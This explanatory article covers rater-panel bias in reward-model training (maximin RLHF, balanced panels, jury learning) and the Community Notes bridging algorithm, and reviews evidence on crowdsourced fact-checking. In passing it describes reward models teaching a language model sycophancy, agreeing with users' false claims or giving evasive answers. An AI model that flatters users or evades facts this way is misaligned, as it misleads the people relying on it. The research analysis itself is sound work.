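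Ordinary quality checks miss this kind of bias. Developers typically test a reward model on choices they held back from training, but those choices come from the same raters, so in the 60–40 example they also split 60 to 40. A reward model that always prefers the answer further to the left would match 60% of them, which is the best any single ranking could do. One that put the balanced answer first would do worse. Measuring agreement between raters doesn't help either, since a panel drawn entirely from one party would agree more than a mixed one. To detect the bias, developers need information from outside the panel, such as ratings from people recruited elsewhere or facts they can check.

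### Training for the worst-off group

Maximin training maximizes the reward of the worst-off group instead of the average reward. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first sort raters into groups according to their choices. They fit a separate reward model for each group, move each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices, and repeat until the groups stop changing. In each round of training, they find the group with the lowest current reward and adjust the language model to raise that group's reward.

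One study tested maximin training on two groups of raters with different tastes, both simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, a single pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, this fell to 42%, worse than guessing. In one set of comparisons with the original model, a model trained on the pooled reward from the unequal groups won 55% of the time by the larger group's standards and 45% by the smaller group's. A model trained with maximin won 58% of the time by the larger group's standards and 60% by the smaller group's.

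In the example with three answers, suppose again that each side values its favourite at 1 and its least favourite at 0. Either one-sided answer gives one group 0, so the balanced answer is best of the three under maximin, whether the panel splits 60 to 40 or 90 to 10. A language model could also give the left answer half the time and the right answer half the time, which gives each group 0.5 on average. The balanced answer beats this mix under maximin only if both groups value it above 0.5. In the approval scores from Stray and colleagues, the balanced answer does better, at about 0.68 for each side compared with about 0.61 for the mix.

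These calculations assume the two groups' rewards are comparable. But preference data determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues note, so each group's overall level is arbitrary. If the left group's scores were all ten points higher, maximin would optimize only the right group's reward. The developer has to choose a common zero point, for instance by measuring each group's reward as its improvement over the starting model.

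Even when rewards are comparable, maximin can let a group that is hard to please determine the result. Suppose right-wing raters value the left-wing, balanced and right-wing answers at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and left-wing raters value them at 1, 0.9 and 0.5. Right-wing raters are worse off with every answer, so maximin picks the right-wing answer. Compared with the balanced answer, this raises the reward for right-wing raters by 0.1 and lowers it for left-wing raters by 0.4. Maximin also gives raters a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, proved that in their version of the method, the group with the lowest reward has the weakest preferences between answers. Training may therefore concentrate on the people who care least about which answer the model gives.

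A mistaken group can have the same power. Suppose 5% of raters believe that crime doubled when it had actually fallen, and they value an accurate answer at 0 and a false one at 1. Everyone else values the accurate answer at 1 and the false one at 0.3. If both groups value an evasive answer at 0.6, maximin selects the evasive answer, even though the accurate one has an average value of 0.95.

The developer may also misjudge what the worst-off group wants if that group is small, because the group's reward model learns from few ratings. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of the original maximin experiments, in which a majority preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred short ones. Maximin brought the minority's results roughly level with the majority's only when the minority made up at least about 20% of the raters. Their alternative uses everyone's ratings to learn features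 that matter to all groups, then learns how much weight each group gives those features. This improved results for small groups, but the method still has to learn a small group's weights from that group's few ratings.

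## Does a politically balanced panel of raters solve the problem?

A politically balanced panel solves part of the problem. It prevents one party's raters from outvoting the other's, and when raters judge facts, their opposing biases can cancel out. But it doesn't correct biases that both parties share, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user. Most of the evidence comes from crowdsourced fact-checking, where researchers have compared balanced panels with professional fact-checkers.

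### Balanced panels and professional fact-checkers

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, compared how 1,128 Americans and three professional fact-checkers rated 207 news articles. Facebook supplied the articles, favouring ones that its systems had flagged as possibly misleading, that were spreading widely, or that dealt with civic or health topics. The professionals read each article in full and researched it. The other participants, recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, read only the headline and opening sentence of 20 randomly assigned articles, spending about 36 seconds on each. Everyone answered the same seven questions about each article, such as whether it was accurate and whether the event really happened, and the researchers averaged the answers into one rating.

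About 54% of the participants preferred the Democrats, so the researchers balanced the panels afterwards. For each article, they drew equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans at random and averaged their ratings. They did this 1,000 times for each panel size.

The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. A panel of eight participants who could see the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating, and a panel of 12 who could not see it had a correlation of 0.57. Neither correlation was significantly below 0.62. A panel of 22 who could see the publisher's name reached 0.66, which was significantly above 0.62.

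This comparison somewhat favors the panels, because the average of three fact-checkers is steadier than any one of them and so easier to match. A correlation of 0.58 with the average corresponds to roughly 0.50 with a single fact-checker, and 0.66 to roughly 0.57. On that stricter comparison, even the larger panel falls a little short of a professional.

The panels did relatively well on politics. The fact-checkers agreed with each other less on political articles (0.56) than on others (0.69), but the panels agreed with the fact-checkers equally well on both.

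Balance itself may not have made the panels more accurate. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, and a panel of 26 Democrats did about as well as a balanced panel of the same size. Allen and colleagues cite other research in which balanced groups outperformed one-party groups, but their own results mainly show that including both parties sacrifices little accuracy. That finding still matters for public trust. In a poll they cite, 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers were biased.

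*Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, a 2024 review by Cameron Martel and three colleagues, was similarly favourable. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, the review found that the judgements of panels as small as 20 people track those of professionals. It also warned that a popular belief can be wrong and that political groups can coordinate attacks on content they dislike. Three of the four reviewers had worked on the 2021 study. A separate group, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, also reached a positive conclusion in *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation* (2021), after having liberals and conservatives judge 374 articles, in some cases after searching for evidence.

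Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, came to the opposite conclusion. Each day they took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites, one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one with no clear slant. About 90 Americans and several professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of publication. Across 135 articles, balanced panels and randomly chosen panels both matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time. A single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time.

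*A Modest Ox* (2021), by two of these researchers, Sanderson and Tucker, suggests why the results differ. Allen's articles came from both mainstream and low-quality sites, and many were months or years old, so the facts were well established. Godel's raters also read whole articles instead of headlines. People who rate AI answers about breaking news are probably more like Godel's raters, because they have few reliable accounts to compare the answers against.

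### Assigned and self-chosen ratings

Allen and colleagues decided which articles each person rated, asked about accuracy instead of approval, and gave both parties equal weight. These choices helped opposing biases cancel, but the biases cancel completely only when they are equally strong on both sides.

Ditto and colleagues pooled experiments on many topics and found that, on average, liberals and conservatives were about equally biased. This is encouraging, but one party may care much more than the other about a particular claim.

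When people choose what to rate, a panel with equal numbers from each party can still give lopsided results. Suppose 80% of each party's members approve of an answer on their own side and 20% approve of one on the other side. If everyone rates everything, both answers get 50% approval. Now suppose party B's members seek out answers they dislike, so they are twice as likely as party A's members to rate the answer on A's side. Its approval falls to 40%, while the answer on B's side stays at 50%. The developer could correct this by averaging each party's ratings of an answer separately and giving the two averages equal weight, but only if the people who chose to rate it were typical of their party.

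Volunteers with strong political motives are not necessarily less accurate. In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen and colleagues tested this in a survey of 2,380 Americans, who could flag any of 80 headlines as false or misleading if they wrote an explanation. The researchers measured political motivation by combining how much people disliked the other party, how extreme their views were and how much they knew about politics. The more motivated half flagged about twice as many headlines, and 77% of their flags were on false ones, compared with 61.5% for the other half. The more motivated half were also more biased towards flagging headlines that favoured the other party. Because political knowledge was part of the measure, some of their accuracy may have come from knowing more.

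The researchers found a similar pattern in the first months of Birdwatch, the pilot for Community Notes. 74% of the users admitted to the programme never wrote a note, and the more politically extreme users flagged more tweets. Professional fact-checkers reviewed 461 of the flagged tweets and agreed with about 79% of the flags, whether they came from the more or the less extreme half of users. About 83% of the flags were on tweets that favoured the other side. About four in five of those flags were correct, compared with about seven in ten of the flags on tweets that favoured the user's own side.

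A later version of the paper, *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, adds that these users also supply high-quality ratings without undermining the system's overall results.

A developer therefore has little reason to exclude raters just for being strongly partisan. But accurate volunteers can still produce an uneven record. If each party mostly checks the other's claims, the party with more volunteers will have fewer of its own false claims exposed. A company that learns from feedback buttons has the same problem because its users choose which answers to rate. Contractors avoid this problem when they are assigned the comparisons, but they are usually asked which answer is better, and their politics can affect that judgment more than a judgment about accuracy.

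### Models trained on liberal and conservative ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined how the make-up of a panel affects a trained language model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI answers on toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness (correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions), for a total of 27,375 ratings.

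The prompts were about gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training. For some answers, the researchers had told the model to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher than liberals', a modest difference. If a liberal had a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer was emotionally aware, a similar conservative would have a 56% chance. The gap for sensitivity was about the same size, and the researchers found no significant difference on toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness.

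The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train separate copies of seven open models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, with the same number of ratings from each group. As judged by GPT-4o-mini, the copies trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers about 5 percentage points more often. If conservatives had only given higher scores overall, both groups would have ranked the answers in the same order, and the models should have turned out much the same. The small difference suggests that the two groups also ranked some answers differently, although they may not have rated exactly the same ones.

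Raters also disagreed widely within each group. Agreement on toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A handful of conservatives on a panel therefore can't reliably represent conservatives in general.

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement when combining toxicity ratings from the whole panel. They trained models on the combined ratings and measured how far toxicity fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

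| What the models were trained on | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating cut toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging did nearly as well, so the experiment is evidence against majority voting, not against averaging. Each answer had only about three raters using a five-point scale, so all of them could easily give different ratings. The researchers broke such ties at random, which may be why majority voting did barely better than using one person's rating. Training only on answers with unanimous ratings probably did worst because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, which left little data.

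The experiment shows that the choice of raters affects a model, but it did not compare a balanced panel with a lopsided one or measure sycophancy. Liberals and conservatives also gave similar ratings for toxicity, and the best way to combine ratings could be different for a question that divides them.

### Quotas and weights

The most direct way to balance a panel is to set a quota for each political group. This stops the panel from leaning towards whichever group is easier to recruit. But quotas can be hard to fill. Ali and colleagues aimed for a balanced range of political views but ended up with 587 liberals, 300 centrists and 208 conservatives.

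A panel with equal numbers from each party may still lean to one side on a particular issue. If 90% of the Democrats and 40% of the Republicans on such a panel support a policy, the panel will split 65 to 35 in its favour. Stray and colleagues found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little connection with the main liberal–conservative divide, so a panel balanced by party could be badly unbalanced on those issues. A developer could instead ask raters for their views on each issue and balance the panel by their answers, if there are enough raters on both sides. This takes more time, and it may prompt raters to think about their political loyalties just before they judge an answer.

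A balanced pool doesn't guarantee a balanced group of raters for each answer. If a developer randomly assigns three people from an evenly split pool, all three will belong to the same party a quarter of the time. These imbalances tend to cancel out over thousands of prompts, but the ratings for any one answer may be lopsided.

Using more raters per answer helps, but it can be expensive. Allen and colleagues paid about $0.90 per article for a panel of ten, because reading a headline takes little time. Ali and colleagues paid each rater about $1.10 to rate one answer on all five qualities. At that price, ten raters would cost about $11 per answer, and three would cost about $3.30.

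If the panel is already lopsided, the developer can give more weight to the smaller group. To give Ali's liberals and conservatives equal influence, each conservative's ratings would have to count about 2.8 times as much as each liberal's. This removes the larger group's advantage without recruiting anyone new, but it makes the result less precise because it depends more heavily on the smaller group. The 795 liberals and conservatives would give about as much information as 614 evenly split people.

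Weighting also can't correct for raters who don't represent their own group. If the conservatives who sign up for online rating work are younger or more moderate than other conservatives, counting each of them 2.8 times magnifies the difference. Weighting requires the developer to have recorded each rater's politics, which raters may not want to disclose.

### Predicted votes

A developer can also predict how absent raters would have voted. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model learns to predict each rater's judgements from the item and the rater's background and other ratings. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six liberals and six conservatives, and combines their predicted votes. Ali and colleagues cite this work to support the point that modelling individual raters can recover minority views that majority voting loses.

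This method can give every answer a balanced jury, even if only three people rated it or all its raters belonged to one party. It also makes the choice of jury explicit, so others can dispute it. But the predictions are least reliable for the groups where they are most needed. In Ali's data, a model would have to learn what conservatives think from 208 people who rated five answers each. Since those people often disagreed, it might learn something closer to a stereotype. The developer would have to test the predictions on new ratings from real conservatives, so it would still need to recruit some of the raters the method was supposed to replace.

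Jury learning also reproduces raters' partisan biases when it predicts their votes accurately, so the developer would still depend on the two sides' biases cancelling out, as with a panel of real people.

### Who wrote the prompt

Quotas, weights and predicted votes change which raters count. A developer can also change whose prompts the raters rate. If the answers are judged by independent raters from both parties rather than by the users who wrote the prompts, the raters' beliefs no longer always favour the user.

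Independent raters have disadvantages too. They may not know what the asker needed, and they may defer to the asker. The balanced panel in the earlier example did this, and so taught a model to agree with both parties' false claims. The developer also gives up a large supply of free feedback from users.

Hiding the user's opinion from raters might reduce deference. For the false claim about crime, raters could see a neutral question about whether crime had risen, along with the two answers. They could judge which answer was more accurate without knowing which one would please the user. But they couldn't judge whether an answer corrected the user tactfully, so the developer would need a separate rating for that. Many answers would also reveal the user's opinion by responding to it directly.

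Outsiders can assess a company's panel only if they know the raters' politics, the instructions they followed, who chose the items and how the company combined the ratings. Ali and colleagues published the definitions that raters saw and the panel's political make-up, so readers can tell that the panel leaned liberal. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update do not describe the politics of the users whose feedback the company used.

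### Facts and values

A balanced panel is more useful for questions of fact than for questions of value. When partisan errors about a news article cancel out, the combined rating reflects the raters' shared sense of whether the article is accurate. Preferences about the police budget are not errors around a correct answer, so cancelling them may leave very little, as happened when the evenly split panel gave all three answers the same reward.

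The approval scores from Stray and colleagues showed that it can help to ask raters how much they approve of each answer instead of which one they prefer. But an average can still hide disagreement between the two sides. If one side rates an answer at 0.95 and the other at 0.50, its average is about 0.73, which is higher than the average for an answer that both sides rate at 0.70.

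## How does a bridging algorithm separate quality from viewpoint?

A bridging algorithm estimates how much of each rating comes from a match between the rater's viewpoint and the item's, then scores the item on the approval that remains. This score is a proxy for quality and can differ from accuracy. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), written at Twitter (now X), describes the best-documented example, the algorithm behind Community Notes.

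Birdwatch's algorithm is a form of bridging-based ranking, which promotes items that people on different sides of a divide respond to well. Social media feeds usually promote whatever gets the most engagement. Wojcik and colleagues mention two other examples of bridging-based ranking, a leaderboard of Twitter users whose posts both Democrats and Republicans liked, and Polis, an online consultation tool that sorts participants into opinion groups and promotes statements with support across those groups. Both divide people into groups, whereas Birdwatch places them along a continuous line. Andreou and Sirivianos credit Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) with generalising the idea, which now has advocates in recommender systems and governance.

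### The four parts of a predicted rating

Raters mark a note as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It predicts each rating by adding four terms:

predicted rating = global average + rater's leniency + note's intercept + (rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor)

The global average is one number for the whole dataset. Leniency is a rater's general tendency to find notes helpful. If the global average is 0.5 and a rater's leniency is 0.3, the prediction is already 0.8 before any term for the note is added, so a Helpful rating from this person is weak evidence about the note. A note's intercept is its appeal to raters in general, and Community Notes uses it as the helpfulness score.

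The last term accounts for viewpoint. It is the product of the rater's factor and the note's factor, so it raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. Raj's correction for how people use rating scales had no such term.

The formula is a form of matrix factorisation, which the Netflix Prize competition made famous as a way to recommend films. A film service uses the product of the user and film factors to find films that suit each customer. Community Notes instead leaves this product out of a note's score and gives each note a single score for all readers.

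### Three notes and two camps

Suppose raters on the left have a factor of +1, raters on the right have −1, no rater is unusually lenient, and the global average is 0.5. The left finds note A helpful, the right finds note B helpful, and both find note C helpful. If we ignore the penalties described below, the intercepts and factors in this table reproduce every rating exactly.

| Note | Left's rating | Right's rating | Intercept | Factor | Plain average, equal panel | Plain average, three left and one right |
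|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For example, the prediction for a left-wing rater on note A is 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1. Community Notes requires an intercept of at least 0.40, so only C passes. If the panel has three left-wing raters and one right-wing rater, the plain average puts A far ahead of B, but the intercepts of A and B stay equal because the same numbers still fit every rating.

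Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gaming Consensus* that once the raters' numbers are fixed, a note's factor and intercept can be found by fitting a straight line to a graph with the raters' viewpoint factors along the bottom and their ratings up the side. The slope of the line is the note's factor. The intercept is the line's height above the global average at a viewpoint of zero, midway between the camps. Adding left-wing raters who agree with the first ones doesn't move the line, because it already passes through the spot where their points fall, at one end of the graph.

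The intercept is still an average of the two sides, but it weights them equally however many raters each has. One side's enthusiasm can make up for the other's doubts, as in a balanced panel's average, but the high threshold forces both sides to approve. An intercept of 0.40 requires the two sides' ratings to average 0.90, and since neither side can go above 1, the less enthusiastic side must be at 0.80 or higher.

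The guarantee is weaker on X's real data. Selvam and colleagues use a global average of 0.17, and at that lower average, a note can reach 0.40 with less support from the side that likes it less. X also blocks notes whose viewpoint factor is 0.5 or more in either direction, and it requires at least four Helpful ratings from raters on each side of zero.

### Why the penalties are unequal

The algorithm has to find all these numbers from the ratings alone. It chooses the values that minimise

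squared prediction errors + 0.15 × squared intercepts + 0.03 × squared factors

added up over all the ratings. The 0.15 penalty applies to the global average and the raters' leniency as well as to the notes' intercepts. The 0.03 penalty applies to the viewpoint factors of both raters and notes. Penalties like these stop a model from reading too much into a handful of ratings, which was a serious risk for Birdwatch, where the median note in the early data had only four.

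Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the penalty on factors, the model attributes approval to viewpoint wherever it can. Suppose four left-wing raters find a note helpful and nobody on the right has rated it. The prediction has to rise from 0.5 to 1, but the ratings can't show whether the note is good or just left-wing. An intercept of 0.5, a factor of 0.5, or any mixture that adds up to 0.5 would fit equally well, so the penalties determine which combination the model uses.

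| Penalty on intercepts | Penalty on factors | Note's intercept | Note's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

If the penalties were swapped, as in the bottom row, the note would pass the threshold with no ratings from the right. Wojcik and colleagues chose the penalties in the top row because they thought displaying a poor note was worse than missing a good one.

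The penalties change the three-note example only slightly. With three left-wing raters and one right-wing rater, A's intercept becomes about 0.01 and B's about −0.01. C's falls from 0.5 to 0.42, which is still enough to pass.

### The rule in current use

The 2022 version rated a note Helpful if its intercept was 0.40 or more and Not Helpful if it was −0.08 or less. Notes in between needed more ratings. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, report that 0.40 is still the typical threshold for Helpful, and they put the threshold for Not Helpful at −0.05.

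The algorithm fitted the model twice. Between the two rounds, it removed raters who had matched the provisional result on fewer than 66% of the ratings that counted, along with people whose own notes had scored poorly. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. They were meant to keep out careless or hostile raters, but they also reduced the influence of anyone who often disagreed with the result both camps reached.

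X has since added to the system, but matrix factorisation with the same formula still determines each note's final status. The Community Notes ranking guide (2025) describes a Core model for regions where the programme is well established, an Expansion model for newer ones, and Topic models for particular subjects. All of them apply the same method to different subsets of the ratings, though the Topic models skip the filter on raters because it would leave them too little data. According to Community Notes, every note that qualifies waits at least 30 minutes before it appears, and up to 180 if a separate model predicts that it will soon lose its Helpful status.

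In November 2025, X announced a pilot of a new way to aggregate scores, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions. The 2026 pipeline that Andreou and Sirivianos describe includes the older models and a "Gaussian aggregation", which also represents each viewpoint with a single factor.

### Finding the sides without party labels

The algorithm has no information about anyone's party. In the three-note example with equal camps, each rater finds two notes helpful, so all raters look equally lenient. Half the raters find note A helpful, and half find note B helpful. Using only leniency and intercepts, the best prediction for every rating of A and B is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time.

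These errors disappear if the raters who liked A and the raters who liked B get factors with opposite signs. The algorithm starts with small random factors and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the total, so it arrives at this split without any information about what the notes are about. Which camp gets the positive sign is random.

The axis is therefore whatever best explains the disagreement. If raters had mostly disagreed about whether notes should be long or short, the axis would run from long to short, and a note would need approval from both those who prefer long notes and those who prefer short ones. For this reason, Bertani and colleagues warn against treating the axis as a direct measure of ideology.

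In the United States, the axis turns out to be largely political. In *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) estimated the politics of X accounts from the politicians they followed, without using any ratings of notes, and compared these estimates with the factors of notes on the accounts' posts. They found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had factors on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had factors on the other. The match was looser for accounts in general. If one note were drawn from each side of the axis, ordering the two by the estimated politics of the accounts that made the posts would be correct about 82% of the time.

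### A second line of disagreement

Wojcik and colleagues used a single factor because a second made predictions only slightly more accurate and made the results harder to interpret and replicate. They had about 124,000 ratings after filtering, and expected to add factors as the programme grew. Selvam and colleagues report that X still uses only one factor. They caution that extra factors might represent differences in taste, such as writing style or humour, and that the algorithm would then reward notes for bridging those differences.

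Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one factor is enough. They fitted versions of the model to 55.7 million ratings and used them to predict ratings they had held back. The typical error was 0.38 with no factors, 0.31 with one and 0.29 with two. A third factor lowered it by less than 0.001. When they randomly shuffled the ratings, a model with two factors predicted no better than one with none, so the improvement in the original data reflects a real pattern.

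The first axis seems to separate left from right. Notes about immigration, elections and climate divided raters most along it, and notes about scams and cryptocurrency divided them least. On the second axis, notes about COVID vaccines and the war in Ukraine were furthest from zero on average, while notes about immigration were close to zero. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret this axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. For example, two conservatives could differ on whether to believe official vaccine statistics.

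To check whether the second axis reflected more than which topics cause arguments, the researchers estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of COVID and Ukraine notes. For both topics, raters' positions on the second axis improved the predictions more than their positions on the first. People therefore carry some second viewpoint from one subject to another. This viewpoint may not be trust in institutions, because nobody asked the raters whom they trusted, and the second axis in this test resembled the main analysis's first axis as much as its second. Its correlation with each was weak, at 0.26 in absolute value. Part of the viewpoint may also reflect differences between regions or languages.

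A note's position on the second axis is closely related to whether readers see it. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X published 71.5% of the fifth closest to zero on the second axis, but only 11.7% of the fifth furthest from it. Adding a second factor to the model would not get the furthest fifth published under the current rule, because their intercepts are low with or without it. It would help explain the low intercepts by showing that people at one end of the axis find these notes helpful. X would then have to decide whether a note should bridge both divides, which is stricter than the current rule, or only one, which is looser.

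### Countries with several political divides

X developed the algorithm in the United States, where a single left–right scale describes politics fairly well. Elsewhere, parties may also compete over religion, region or attitudes to elites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the learned axis with a left–right scale and an anti-elite scale in 13 countries and concluded that the axis captured each country's main divide.

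When the single factor represents left and right, the algorithm can miss other divides. Suppose left and right disagree about most things, but independence for one region splits both camps. If half the raters in each camp support independence, a note that only the supporters find helpful averages 0.5 in both camps. With a global average of 0.5, its intercept is zero. But if 90% of the raters in each camp support independence, the same note averages 0.9 in both, so its intercept is 0.40 and it passes, although no opponent of independence found it helpful.

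The score works like a plain average on a divide that the model doesn't represent, so the larger side wins. A second factor would fix this example by attributing the note's support to views on independence. Separate models for each country would fix it only if one of them learned independence as its main axis.

### What the method needs from its raters

Raters on different sides have to rate some of the same items. If the left rated only one set of notes and the right rated only another, the algorithm could reverse the signs of all the factors in one set without changing any prediction, so the ratings would not show whether the two groups shared a viewpoint or held opposing ones. X's volunteers choose what to rate, so the overlap depends on their habits. A developer who assigns AI answers to paid raters could create the overlap deliberately.

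The algorithm also needs enough ratings from each person to estimate their viewpoint. Community Notes ignores people with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five, but even above those minimums the penalties pull the factors of inexperienced raters towards zero. A strong partisan with few ratings therefore looks like a moderate. If the four left-wing raters in the earlier example had factors of 0.2 instead of 1, the note that only they had rated would get an intercept of 0.37 instead of 0.08, just short of the threshold.

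The most active raters have the most influence on where the viewpoint axis lies. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed, 1% of raters supplied 23.1% of the ratings and 10% supplied 61.5%. If those raters argue about different things from everyone else, the algorithm will bridge their disagreements instead of the public's.

Finally, each item needs enough ratings from both camps, and these are hard to get in small communities. The median note in Greek script had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of the Greek notes, compared with 10.85% overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.68%, so the shortage of ratings accounts for the gap. They recommend recruiting more raters in such languages. Lowering the threshold would be riskier, because an organised group is easiest to assemble in a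 small community.

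## How well has bridging worked in crowdsourced fact-checking?

Bridging has done well at choosing notes that people in both parties find helpful, and people who see published notes share misleading posts less. But X publishes only about one note in ten, often after most of the sharing has happened. There has also been much less research on whether the published notes are true.

### What readers thought of the notes

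Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. One group saw a potentially misleading post alone, and another saw it with a note. Both groups said whether they agreed with the post's main claim. A third group saw the post with its note and said how helpful the note was.

The December 2021 survey compared bridging with Birdwatch's earlier rule, under which at least 84% of a note's ratings had to be "Helpful". The table shows how many people found the notes at least somewhat helpful.

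| Respondents | Notes chosen by the 84% rule | Notes chosen by bridging |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 71% | 75% |
| Independents | 41% | 51% |
| Republicans | 35% | 47% |

Approval rose most among Republicans, though the 47% has a margin of error of about 12 points.

Bridging also seemed to pick more persuasive notes. People who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. But the two rules chose notes on different posts. Among people who saw no note, about 32% agreed with the posts in the bridging set and 23% with those in the other set, so there was more agreement for the bridging notes to reduce.

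The researchers used this survey to choose their algorithm from several candidates, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's results. Their April 2022 survey is a fairer test because it used 46 new notes. In it, 78% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans found the notes at least somewhat helpful. The notes reduced agreement with the misleading posts by 26%, with no significant difference between the parties.

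The notes did not make people rate the posts as less accurate overall. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accepted that a claim was wrong but felt the post still expressed a larger truth.

### Effects on sharing

From July to September 2022, Twitter let a random 20% of its American users see published notes below posts. These users liked the posts 28 to 34% less often than a comparison group who saw no notes, and reposted them 28 to 30% less often. This is strong evidence that notes reduce sharing, but it doesn't show that bridging chose better notes than another rule would have, because the comparison group saw no notes.

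Later research mostly agrees that notes reduce sharing. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), a review, reports that notes also make people more likely to delete or retract misleading posts. It cites evidence that suggesting a relevant news article reduces belief and the intention to repost about as much as a note does. But notes also prompt angrier replies, and they can bring a post's author more likes and followers by drawing attention to the post.

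### Are the published notes true?

Wojcik and colleagues did not compare the notes with expert judgements, and they removed three notes with factual errors from each survey to avoid misinforming participants. Their results therefore can't show how often bridging selects a false note.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) cites research on notes about COVID vaccine misinformation as evidence that the algorithm selects accurate notes. Matthew Allen and six colleagues published that research in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024. Experts can check most claims about vaccines against a large body of research, so accuracy there may not carry over to notes about a politician's record or last week's crime figures.

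Checking only published notes also misses the good notes that an algorithm fails to publish, so an algorithm could get a perfect score while withholding most of the good notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that, among misleading posts that had an accurate note, X never showed the note on 74%.

*Fact-check?* (2026) examines 19,042 posts that people had asked to have checked, including posts without published notes. It uses Grok's verdicts in place of expert judgements.

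| | Posts Grok judged false | Posts Grok judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wrote a note flagging the post | 25.4% | 10.0% |
| X displayed a note, if somebody had written one | 27.5% | 15.5% |
| X displayed a note, out of all posts | 7.0% | 1.6% |

False posts were over four times as likely as true ones to end up with a displayed note. People were 2.5 times as likely to write a note on a false post as on a true one, and X was 1.8 times as likely to display the notes written on false posts. The difference therefore came more from people's choices about which posts to write notes on than from the ratings and the algorithm.

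Of the notes displayed on posts that Grok rated true, about 37% added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim, so they were not necessarily mistakes. In some of the other cases, Grok may have been wrong and the note right.

### Coverage and delay

X had published about 11% of the notes that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed. Truong and colleagues report that the share published fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) also describes a broad decline since spring 2024. Meta, which uses the same core algorithm, reported publishing about 6% of its notes.

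A shortage of ratings is probably making this worse. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), people submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while the number of ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore hardly changed, so more notes will fail because too few people rated them.

Writers may also stop contributing. The share still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024, and Truong and colleagues point out that people whose notes never appear are less likely to continue.

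Notes that do appear often take hours to do so. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 6.2 hours from when a note is written to when it reaches Helpful status. The average is 21.7 hours because a few notes take very long. Both figures exclude the time before someone writes the note. For misleading posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before the first note, and another 7.2 hours before the raters reached a verdict.

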